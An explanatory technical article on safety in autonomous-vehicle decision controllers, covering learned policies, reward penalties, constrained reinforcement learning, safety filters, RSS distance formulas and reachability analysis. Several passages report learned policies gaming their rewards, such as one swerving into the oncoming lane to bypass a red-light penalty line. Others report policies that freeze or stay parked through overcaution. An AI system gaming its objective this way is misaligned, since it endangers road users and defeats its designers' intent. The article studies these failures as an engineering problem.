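# Autonomous driving decisions under safety constraints: learned policies, limits on actions and human intervention

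## How a layered driving controller makes a decision

An autonomous vehicle's decision controller is the software that chooses, several times a second, what the vehicle does next. A layered controller splits this work between components. A learned policy, usually a neural network, proposes an action based on what the vehicle perceives. A safety filter checks the proposal and approves, changes or replaces it. A person may supervise both, from the driver's seat or remotely, with the power to take over or only to advise.

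Commercial vehicles already work roughly this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces trajectories for the company's robotaxis and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Research prototypes use much simpler parts, so it is easier to trace a single decision through them.

### One lane change

A car drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a motorway with two lanes in each direction. A truck 60 m ahead is travelling at 20 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 5 m every second, and the car would hit the truck in 12 seconds if neither changed speed. Another car is 40 m behind in the left lane, travelling at 30 m/s. The controller can slow down and follow the truck, or pull out and pass.

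Perception software first uses camera, radar and lidar signals to estimate where everything is and how fast it is moving. These estimates make up the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tracks five vehicles, which are the car itself and its neighbours ahead and behind in both lanes. Five numbers describe each vehicle's position along and across the road, speed in both directions, and heading. Four more values record the car's lane, whether it is near the lane boundary, its target lane and its desired speed, making 29 in all. If a neighbour is missing, the software substitutes an imaginary vehicle that poses no danger, placed at the edge of sensor range and either ahead at the speed limit or behind at a standstill. Yan and colleagues took the true positions from their simulator, but a car on the road has only estimates, and its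 software may treat the slot behind it as empty because the sensors missed a motorcycle there.

The policy now proposes an action, which in the same study is one of five: speed up, hold speed, slow down, change left or change right. Other policies produce more detailed outputs. The driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, predicts 64 future positions at ten per second, a path of a little over six seconds, or about 160 m at 25 m/s. Some policies output steering, throttle and brake commands directly. Suppose the policy here proposes "change left".

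The safety filter checks each proposed manoeuvre before the car carries it out. *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (2019) describes one of the simplest filters. It projects the car's planned path forward, assumes that surrounding vehicles keep their speed and lane, and cancels the manoeuvre if the predicted distance to any of them falls below a threshold. For example, if a lane change takes four seconds and a car 40 m behind is closing at 5 m/s, the gap would shrink to 20 m. With a threshold of 25 m, the filter would cancel the lane change and the car would stay in its lane.

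That rule has two weaknesses. First, staying behind the truck is safe only if the car also brakes in time. Second, the forecast is correct only if the car behind holds its speed. If that car accelerates at just 1 m/s², the gap after four seconds is 12 m. The 2019 paper claims "absolute security" for its rule, but a constant-speed forecast cannot provide that. More recent filters check an action against a range of movements that other vehicles might make. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model ranks driving actions, and a checker goes down the list until it finds one that it can verify as safe. With the list "change left, slow down, hold speed", the car would probably slow down. SanDRA also prepares a fail-safe plan in parallel, in case no action on the list passes.

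A lower-level controller then converts the action that passed the filter into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure, the vehicle moves, and the sensors report a new state. Delay matters at every step because the car keeps moving. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, during which a car at 25 m/s covers about 2.5 m. If a person needs one second to grab the wheel, the car travels 25 m in that time. Engineers must also decide whether the person's command passes through the filter or bypasses it.

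### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually model this cycle as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is one reason the state includes speeds, because positions alone don't show whether the car behind is gaining. Real traffic fits the model imperfectly, because no sensor measures another driver's intentions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version for such cases, in which the policy receives observations instead of the full state.

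A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. The goal is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. If Q is estimated accurately, a policy can pick the action with the highest Q.

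For illustration, suppose each second gives a reward of the car's speed in m/s divided by 25, a lane change subtracts 0.5 once, and γ is 0.9 per second, so that a steady reward of 1 adds up to 10. Settling in behind the truck at 20 m/s is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and passing at 25 m/s is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If pulling out also carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash, which ends the trip and scores −100, passing is worth 0.99 × 9.5 − 0.01 × 100, or about 8.4, and the policy still pulls out. A crash score of −200 would reverse the choice. A safety requirement of this kind is a soft constraint because it is part of the training objective, so the policy can trade it against speed. The filter enforces a hard constraint, which limits every executed action regardless of which action the policy rates highest.

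### Learning from drivers and learning by trial

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of people driving. The training data pair each situation with what the driver did, and training adjusts the network until its output matches. The method is direct and requires no reward function, but Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, point to two inherent problems. The first is that small errors accumulate. A policy that drifts slightly towards the lane line soon reaches positions that are missing from the recordings of careful drivers, and with no example to follow it makes more errors. The second is that a policy that copies its teachers is unlikely to surpass them.

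Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with trial and error. The policy acts, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. Such a policy can discover manoeuvres that nobody demonstrated, and it practises recovering from its own mistakes. It also needs very many attempts, many of them bad, so most training happens in simulation. Developers now commonly combine the two methods. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. Waymo trains its driving system with reinforcement learning in a simulator and also on improved versions of flawed behaviour from the road.

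### From separate modules to one large model

The older way to build a driving system is as a pipeline, in which one module detects objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans a path. Engineers design what passes between the modules. The drawback, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, is that an error in perception passes to the later modules and grows. An end-to-end model replaces the pipeline with a single network that maps sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands, and training adjusts the whole network at once. But the network is opaque, so when such a car pulls out in front of a faster one, engineers may struggle to tell whether it overlooked the other car or misjudged its speed.

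Vision-language-action models add a language model to this design. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) analyzes one such model, in which a language decoder writes out a chain of reasoning that people can read, and an action decoder then generates the steering and acceleration for the next time steps. Developers hope that general knowledge about the world will help in situations too rare for the driving data to cover. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but the car should take another route.

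Sources disagree on whether such a model can drive in real time. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to work alone, so the company uses one for slow deliberation alongside a fast component that handles the immediate driving. NVIDIA's figure of 99 milliseconds suggests that a well-optimised model can run fast enough. But the latency study set out to make Alpamayo faster, and after removing the largest bottleneck it found another in the action decoder. Hu and colleagues call the combination of a slow and a fast component a dual system. The fast component can enforce physical limits, but that alone does not make it a safety filter, because it may be learned too.

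### Three jobs for a person

A person can help train the policy. In the method of Wu and colleagues, a participant watches the policy drive in a simulator during training and takes the steering wheel whenever its driving seems unreasonable. While the person steers, the human action completely replaces the policy's action, and the system stores it as training data. Slow or clumsy steering by the participant may produce a worse policy, but it can't injure anyone in a simulator.

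A supervisor in the vehicle has no such margin. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft from the California DMV, which licenses these vehicles, defines a test driver as a licensed person in the driver's seat who monitors the road and the system and can take over immediately. The DMV finalised the revised rules on 28 April, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

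In remote assistance, a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice, such as a new route around a blocked street, and the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. The boundary differs slightly between rule books. California DMV's draft lets a remote assistant prompt the vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop, while BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. Advice sent over a network would help little with the lane change, which takes four seconds.

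### Who must act when the system fails

The level of driving automation determines that duty. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Each level describes the roles that the design assigns to the person and the system, regardless of what either actually does. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

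Suppose a radar fails when the car is halfway into the left lane. Up to level 2, the person is driving and must already be watching, even with both feet off the pedals. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to respond when the system alerts them. At level 4, even if nobody responds, the system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot continue. At level 5, the system must be able to do the same on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

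Level 4 applies only inside the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system for. The domain also limits what the safety filter has to model. For example, stopping distances are longer on ice than on dry asphalt, but the filter has to account for this only if the domain includes icy roads.

Switching the system off does not meet the level 4 duty. According to the State Assembly's paper, a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic function could treat a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. At motorway speed, a car would travel more than 60 m in that time with nothing controlling it, so designers add a simpler fallback controller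 that takes over when the main one fails.

### Why not rely on one good policy?

A learned policy can handle the lane change smoothly thousands of times and still fail at a combination of speeds and gaps that its training didn't cover. Testing cannot rule this out because there are too many combinations to test. Yan and colleagues use a state that includes 25 numbers describing vehicles, and if each could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁵ combinations. For a policy that works from camera images, there are vastly more. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that end-to-end models trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, dangerous situations.

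The filter has an easier task because it only has to show that this action is acceptable in this state, not that the policy is good everywhere. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) expresses the check as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if it can verify the action as safe and 0 otherwise. The check may reject a safe lane change, which delays the car behind a truck for a few seconds, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Its model can be much simpler than real traffic if it covers everything that real traffic might do, and the safety guarantee depends mostly on this condition. In practice, the guarantee often also excludes crashes that other road users make unavoidable.

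A filter cannot drive well on its own because it can confirm that slowing down and holding speed are both safe, but it cannot rank them. Choosing at random among verified-safe actions would avoid the crashes that the model covers, but it would not reliably get passengers to their destination. Engineers can write rules for choosing, but Yan and colleagues note that hand-written planners tend to fail in complex traffic, which is what first drew researchers to learned policies.

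The industry has not settled on this division of labour. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, argues that competitors take on risk by relying on a single end-to-end model, because even the largest models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, and its safety layer only partly fits the argument for a simple checker. The company describes a "separate, AI-based safety system" that tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic law using techniques such as reinforcement learning. The physical limits may be easy to verify, but any learned part of the checker is hard to prove safe for the same reasons as the policy.

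## Training a policy with safety as a cost

A soft constraint is the weakest way to make a learned policy safe, because after training nothing checks whether the policy respects it.

### Putting a price on collisions

The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when the car hits something. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that near misses then score the same as safe driving. Some designers make the penalty grow with speed. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in simulated traffic where the same policy drives all the moving vehicles. Their penalty is C(1 + 0.1v), with v in m/s, so the penalty for a collision at 25 m/s is 3.5 times the penalty at a standstill. They drew C at random between 0 and 1 for each vehicle, so the traffic included both very careful drivers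 and drivers that largely ignored collisions.

The size of the crash penalty determines how much crash risk the policy accepts to go faster. In the earlier lane change example, following the truck was worth 8 and passing it was worth 9.5. With a crash probability p and a crash penalty C, passing is worth (1 − p) × 9.5 − p × C, so the policy passes whenever p is below 1.5 / (9.5 + C). Raising the penalty lowers this threshold, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. The policy accepts a crash risk of up to 1.4% with a penalty of 100, 0.15% with a penalty of 1,000, and 0.015%, or about one in 6,700, with a penalty of 10,000.

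Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this kind of calculation into a test. They find the level of risk at which a risky option and a safe one have the same expected reward, then compare it with the risk people would accept. Most of the published driving rewards they examined failed. A newer reward has the same problem. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1.0 for reaching the goal, subtracts 0.75 for each collision and lets the vehicle continue afterwards. Before discounting, a vehicle that hits one car and then reaches the goal scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for waiting.

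Raising the penalty can make a policy too cautious, because policies crash often early in training. Suppose an uneventful drive is worth 10, the penalty is 100 and the policy crashes on one drive in five. Driving then scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, and staying parked scores 0, so the policy may learn to stay parked. Trained policies also show milder overcaution. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) reports a policy for skidding cars that succeeded in 81.8% of tests with a safety weight of 0.8. Increasing the weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate.

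A penalty also covers only the events its designer specified. Sisask and colleagues represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised vehicles for crossing it. When they tested a trained policy in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, it sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line. They watched 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA defines running a red light differently.

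### Setting a limit instead

Choosing a penalty is awkward because nobody knows in advance what crash rate it will produce. A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer specify the rate instead. It keeps the reward r for progress, adds a separate cost c for unsafe events, and sets a limit d:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the trips the policy π might produce. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy with return 90 and cost 12 to one with return 70 and cost 5, under a cost limit of 8. The first is better by the standard of ordinary reinforcement learning, but only the second is within the limit.

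The meaning of the limit d depends on how the designer defines the cost. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of 5 to a collision or to hitting the road boundary, and smaller costs to getting too close to either. It also discounts costs by 0.99 per step, at ten steps per second, so a collision ten seconds away counts about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) as much as an immediate one. The paper's limit of 0.2 therefore doesn't translate directly into crashes per trip.

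### How the Lagrangian method finds the penalty

The Lagrangian method is the usual way to solve this problem. It combines the reward, the cost and the limit into one expression:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ determines how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that if λ stays fixed, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc. The multiplier therefore has the same role as the collision penalty, except that the algorithm sets its value instead of the designer.

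Training repeats a short cycle. The current policy drives a batch of trips, and the algorithm measures the average cost Ĵ_C. It adjusts the policy towards a higher r − λc, then updates the multiplier with a step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_C − d))

Suppose each crash has a cost of 1, costs are not discounted, the limit is 0.01 crashes per trip, α is 1,000 and λ starts at 100. In the first batch of 1,000 trips the policy crashes 30 times, a rate of 0.03, so λ rises by 1,000 × 0.02 to 120. Training now penalizes crashes more, and the next batch has 20, so λ rises to 130. The third batch has five crashes, which is under the limit, and λ falls to 125. If the policy stays under the limit, λ keeps falling and can reach zero, at which point training no longer pushes the policy to become safer.

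In theory, with unlimited data, this procedure converges to the best policy that respects the limit, but real training runs stop much earlier. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the Lagrangian method to traffic rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "stop at a red light until it turns green". A monitor tracks the simulated drive and adds a cost whenever the car breaks a rule. The strictest version had a cost limit of 0.02 but a reported cost of 0.25.

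That version still had the lowest collision rate of the methods Zhang and colleagues compared in CARLA, at 0.143, against 0.233 for a standard Lagrangian method and 0.262 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without constraints. The evidence is thin, though, because they ran each method with only three random seeds, and the standard deviations were around 0.1, about as large as the differences. The strict version also completed only about 8% of its routes on average, so these policies were far from driving competently.

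### Constraining each update

Constrained policy optimisation applies the limit to each change in the policy instead of working through a price. At each update, it looks for a new policy π that

maximises the estimated return, subject to estimated J_C(π) ≤ d and distance(π, π_old) ≤ δ

The second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates come from the old policy's trips and become unreliable for policies that differ too much from it. If no nearby policy meets the cost limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. It can still exceed the limit because it relies on estimates of the cost.

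*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) tested this approach on lane keeping, with four simulated cars exploring in parallel and sharing one policy. All three methods compared eventually learned to stay in the lane, but PPO left it several times while learning, and only the two constrained methods kept the expected risk under the limit. The parallel version learned about 35% faster than the original. But lane keeping is an easy case, because lane markings do not react to the car.

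### What a constraint changed at a junction

Junctions without traffic lights are harder. Li, Yu and colleagues simulated one in Highway-Env, a lightweight driving simulator, and compared several training methods, including soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward already included −50 for a collision and +50 for reaching the destination, so the comparison shows roughly what a Lagrangian constraint adds to a plain penalty. A drive counts as a violation if it ended in a collision or a traffic offence, and as frozen if it ran out of time because the car made too little progress.

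| Test | Method | Violations | Frozen | Successful | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed routes, normal traffic | SAC | 21.1% | 3.5% | 75.4% | 8.5 m/s |
| Mixed routes, normal traffic | Lagrangian | 12.4% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 m/s |
| Left turns, dense traffic | SAC | 35.3% | 3.3% | 61.3% | 8.7 m/s |
| Left turns, dense traffic | Lagrangian | 23.1% | 9.4% | 67.8% | 8.1 m/s |

In normal traffic, the constraint mostly replaced violations with standstills. The violation rate fell by 8.7 percentage points, the share of drives in which the car froze rose by 9.6 points, and the success rate barely changed. This is an improvement for passengers, since being stuck is usually better than crashing. But each method had only three training runs, and SAC's violation rate had a standard deviation of 10.7 points across them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

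The training limit also did not prevent an increase in violations in the second test, where traffic was about 50% denser than in the normal test. The Lagrangian policy's violation rate nearly doubled, though it was still lower than SAC's. Part of the rise may be due to the manoeuvre, because every drive in this test was an unprotected left turn.

### Ten crashes in a thousand trips

A policy can meet its safety limit and still crash regularly. A limit of 0.01 expected collisions per trip allows a policy that crashes on one trip in 100, or ten expected crashes over 1,000 trips. If trips are independent, such a policy has a 63% chance of crashing at least once in 100 trips.

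A limit on the average number of crashes per trip also does not control which situations the crashes happen in. Suppose one trip in a hundred includes a cyclist coming up on the inside, and the policy hits the cyclist every time but otherwise drives perfectly. It meets the limit just as well as a policy that crashes equally often but whose crashes are spread evenly over all trips, even though every cyclist who comes up on the inside is hit.

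One response is to give every state its own multiplier, so that dangerous situations are penalized more heavily. Li, Yu and colleagues included one such method, feasible actor-critic, in their comparison. In normal traffic its violation rate was 13.6%, slightly higher than with the single multiplier, and the vehicle froze in 22.1% of drives.

Another approach is to train on the worst outcomes instead of the average. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction β of cases. Li, Yu and colleagues set β to 0.25 in their method. If a policy crashes on 1% of trips, those crashes make up 4% of the worst quarter, so they count four times as heavily as in an ordinary average. Without a safety filter, the policy trained this way still had violations on 10.1% of drives in normal traffic. A smaller β gives crashes more weight, but when the researchers set it too low,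 the policy treated normal situations as dangerous and froze.

Setting the limit d much lower leaves training with few crashes to learn from. Suppose the limit is one crash per 100,000 trips and each batch contains 1,000 trips. A policy exactly at the limit crashes in about one batch out of a hundred. In the other 99, the measured cost is zero, so λ drifts down and crashes are penalized less. When a single crash does occur, the measured rate for that batch is 0.001, a hundred times the limit, and λ jumps.

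### Violations during training and after it

These methods can't be used to train a policy from scratch on public roads, because they learn partly from violations during training. The policy can try any action in any state, and λ rises only after crashes have pushed the measured cost over the limit. In the worked example, the policy crashed 55 times in three batches before λ first came down.

Violations can return after training because the limit applied only to the trips in the training data. Developers normally stop updating λ when training ends, and the vehicle runs only the policy, which proposes actions without reference to d. If real traffic is denser, the road is wetter or other drivers are more aggressive, the expected cost changes and nothing in the policy keeps it within the limit. Krasowski and colleagues add that a policy may learn to act safely while ignoring the task, so low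 cost alone doesn't show that training worked.

### Why developers still use soft constraints

The main advantage of soft constraints over a safety filter is that they don't need a model of the traffic. They only need a record of what went wrong, and the policy learns from experience which situations lead to these failures. This matters because accurate models of interacting traffic are hard to obtain, according to the survey by Li, Jin and colleagues. Besides collisions, developers can assign a cost to broken traffic rules, interventions by the safety filter and takeovers by a person.

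Soft constraints can also make a filter less intrusive. If a policy proposes ten actions per second and one in a hundred fails the safety check, the filter would intervene every ten seconds on average, and passengers would probably feel many of those corrections. If training with soft constraints reduces failures to one in 10,000, the filter would intervene about once every 17 minutes.

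## Computing which actions are safe

A safety filter needs a test that it can apply to every proposed action, and the test must check for more than a collision in the next moment. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m behind a stationary truck, and its brakes can deliver 8 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, so the crash is already unavoidable. Yet for most of the next second, every action would pass a test that checks only the next moment, because none would lead to immediate contact. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff use the established name for this situation, an inevitable collision state.

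### Safety one step at a time

A better test also considers what the car can do afterwards. In the definition of Krasowski and colleagues, an action is verified safe if every state it may lead to is safe and still offers at least one verified-safe action. With S for the set of safe states and A(s′) for the set of verified-safe actions in the next state s′, the check from the first section becomes:

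φ(s, a) = 1 if, for every s′ that may follow, s′ ∈ S and A(s′) ≠ ∅

Safety then follows by induction. If the car starts in a state with a verified-safe action and takes it, the next state is safe and also has a verified-safe action, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. If someone switches the filter on while the car is already tailgating, the proof may not apply because there may be no verified-safe action to start from.

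The definition refers to itself, so it also needs some states whose safety is established independently. One option is to compute a control-invariant set in advance. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set of states in which the vehicle always has an available action that keeps it inside the set. The filter then only has to check that the proposed action keeps the car in the set. The other option is to predict several seconds ahead. The filter approves an action only if the car could follow it with a manoeuvre that ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a standstill where stopping is allowed.

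Both options depend on which next states the filter allows for. Adding possibilities, such as weaker tyre grip or a car ahead that brakes harder, can only shrink the set of verified-safe actions.

### Legal safety

If other road users might do anything at all, no action is guaranteed to be safe in ordinary traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a multi-lane motorway with other cars on every side. Any of them could swerve into it, and it could do nothing to prevent that. A rule against ever being in such a position would prevent the car from driving on public roads.

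Most provable methods therefore aim for a weaker goal. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls it legal safety, which means that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. If everyone met this standard, there would be no collisions. The guarantee doesn't cover crashes that others cause, such as a driver hitting the back of a car waiting at a red light.

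This exclusion limits how well the guarantee protects passengers, because a legally safe car can still crash often if the people around it drive badly. The car may even contribute to some of those crashes. A filter that brakes hard without warning makes a rear-end collision more likely, and the driver behind would usually be blamed.

Many drivers also break the rules routinely. A filter that assumes an oncoming car will keep to a 50 km/h limit calculates that it will travel at most 42 m in three seconds, but at 70 km/h it travels 58 m. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, let the developer choose how closely other road users are expected to follow the rules. They still prefer a guarantee that assumes others obey the law to no guarantee, and they say most probabilistic methods offer none.

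### A safe distance from the car in front

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, turns such assumptions into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, as an interpretation of the legal duty of care. It formalises five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, notes that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions that can be checked than about how to drive safely.

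The best-known condition is the minimum gap between two cars driving in the same direction. The worst case it considers is that the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind keeps accelerating for its whole response time and only then brakes, more gently. The required gap is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_own or harder, and the front car brakes at b_lead at most. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_own = 4 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s².

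| Term | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Travel at the current speed during the response time | 25.0 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra travel from accelerating during that second | 1.0 m |
| (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) | Braking distance from 27 m/s at 4 m/s² | 91.1 m |
| v_f² / (2·b_lead) | Braking distance of the car in front, subtracted | −39.1 m |
| Total | Required gap | 78.1 m |

The derivation compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped, so it is smallest at the end.

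When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must not set off again until the gap is safe. Induction shows that this response prevents rear-end crashes. The gap must become unsafe before any such crash, and at that moment it is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent contact. After the response, either the gap is safe again or the rear car is stationary, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

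Under RSS, a car in traffic calculates the proper response to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, this could conflict with braking for the car in front, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

When two cars meet head-on on a narrow road, both have to brake, so the gap between them must cover both stopping distances. If each is travelling at 10 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the car on its correct side brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², they need a gap of 64 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal safety theorems for the same-direction and head-on rules. It treats the two cases separately, assuming that a car must stop completely before it can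 reverse.

In the lane change from the first section, the car was travelling at 25 m/s, 60 m behind a truck travelling at 20 m/s. With the parameters above, RSS requires a gap of 92 m, so it would have made the car slow down earlier. RSS would not have allowed the car to pull out either. It has a similar rule for sideways distance, and cars in neighbouring lanes may drive close together lengthwise as long as they are far enough apart sideways. But once the car started to pull out, the lengthwise gap to the car behind in the left lane would matter. That car was travelling at 30 m/s, so the gap needed to be 120 m, but it was 40 m. The 2019 rule described earlier, with its threshold of 25 m, also rejected this lane change, but would have allowed it if the other car had been 46 m behind.

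### Who chooses the parameters?

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. Raising b_own from 4 to 6 m/s² reduces the third term to 60.75 m and the whole gap from 78 m to about 48 m. At 25 m/s, a lane of cars 4.5 m long would carry about 1,100 cars an hour with the longer gap and 1,700 with the shorter one. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a longer gap, and the car then has to drop back again. But with the higher b_own, every proper response means braking at 6 m/s² or more, which is uncomfortable for passengers and may be impossible on a slippery road.

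The value for the car in front is harder to choose because that car's braking ability is unknown. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the gap of 78 m is almost 8 m too short. In the worst case the formula allows, the rear car would still be travelling at about 8 m/s when it hit. A higher assumed value is safer but requires a larger gap. With no upper limit on b_lead, the car in front could stop instantly, so the last term vanishes and the gap grows to 117 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads.

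So far, standards only partly specify what a safety model should assume. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) reported that the engineering association IEEE was adapting RSS in a draft standard, P2846. IEEE published the finished standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should include in common scenarios, such as how hard the vehicle in front may brake, but leaves the numerical values open.

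Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other road users to follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) confirms this reliance, because its proof requires every road user involved to meet the RSS responsibility principles. Pek and Althoff also object that RSS lacks a formal specification for checking trajectories while the car is driving. Work such as *Slow Down, Move Over* has since supplied formal models for part of RSS. The objection about other road users is harder to answer, but it applies to any method that aims for legal safety, including Pek and Althoff's own.

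### Predicting everywhere others could go

RSS needs a formula for each type of situation. Set-based reachability instead calculates every position another road user could occupy at each future moment, and accepts a trajectory only if the car never overlaps any of them. The calculation starts from the road user's measured position and speed and applies every movement a simple motion model allows.

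In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff make four basic assumptions about other vehicles. They assume that these vehicles keep their acceleration and braking below a maximum, don't drive backwards, stop accelerating at a set top speed, and change only into lanes with the same direction of travel. If a vehicle breaks one of these assumptions, the software drops that assumption for that vehicle alone, which enlarges the region the vehicle might occupy.

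These regions grow quickly even when everyone obeys the assumptions. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake or accelerate at 8 m/s² could be 16 to 24 m ahead of its starting point after one second. After two seconds the range is 24 to 56 m, and after four it is 25 to 144 m. A top speed of 30 m/s would lower the four-second upper limit to 114 m. In dense traffic such regions soon cover the whole road, so a filter that required a ten-second plan to avoid them all would reject almost every plan.

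The usual solution is to verify only the first part of the plan and an emergency trajectory. The plan may be based on the most likely behavior of other road users. Each cycle works as follows.

1. The software predicts the regions that other road users could occupy over the next few seconds.
2. It finds an emergency trajectory that branches off the intended one and leads to a safe state, usually a standstill.
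3. It checks the combined path against the predicted regions, allowing for the car's own steering and braking errors.
4. If the path passes, the car follows it and stores the new emergency trajectory. If it fails, the car carries out the emergency trajectory from the previous cycle.

The old emergency trajectory is still safe in step 4 because the software already checked it against everything other road users could legally do, including what they have just done. The induction is the same as before, with the stored trajectory as the guaranteed next safe action. Pek and Althoff make the emergency trajectory branch off at the latest point from which an escape still exists, so that the filter intervenes as late as possible.

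The framework's first tests were small. In one, a pedestrian about 20 m ahead steps into the road against a red light while the car approaches at 13.8 m/s. The car avoids a collision by following its emergency trajectory, and the computation takes 14 milliseconds. In another, a vehicle might cut in on a motorway, and the emergency trajectory leads onto the hard shoulder. That computation takes 16 milliseconds, well within a cycle of 50 or 100 milliseconds. The researchers hope only the safety layer will need certification, so that developers could change a learned planner freely.

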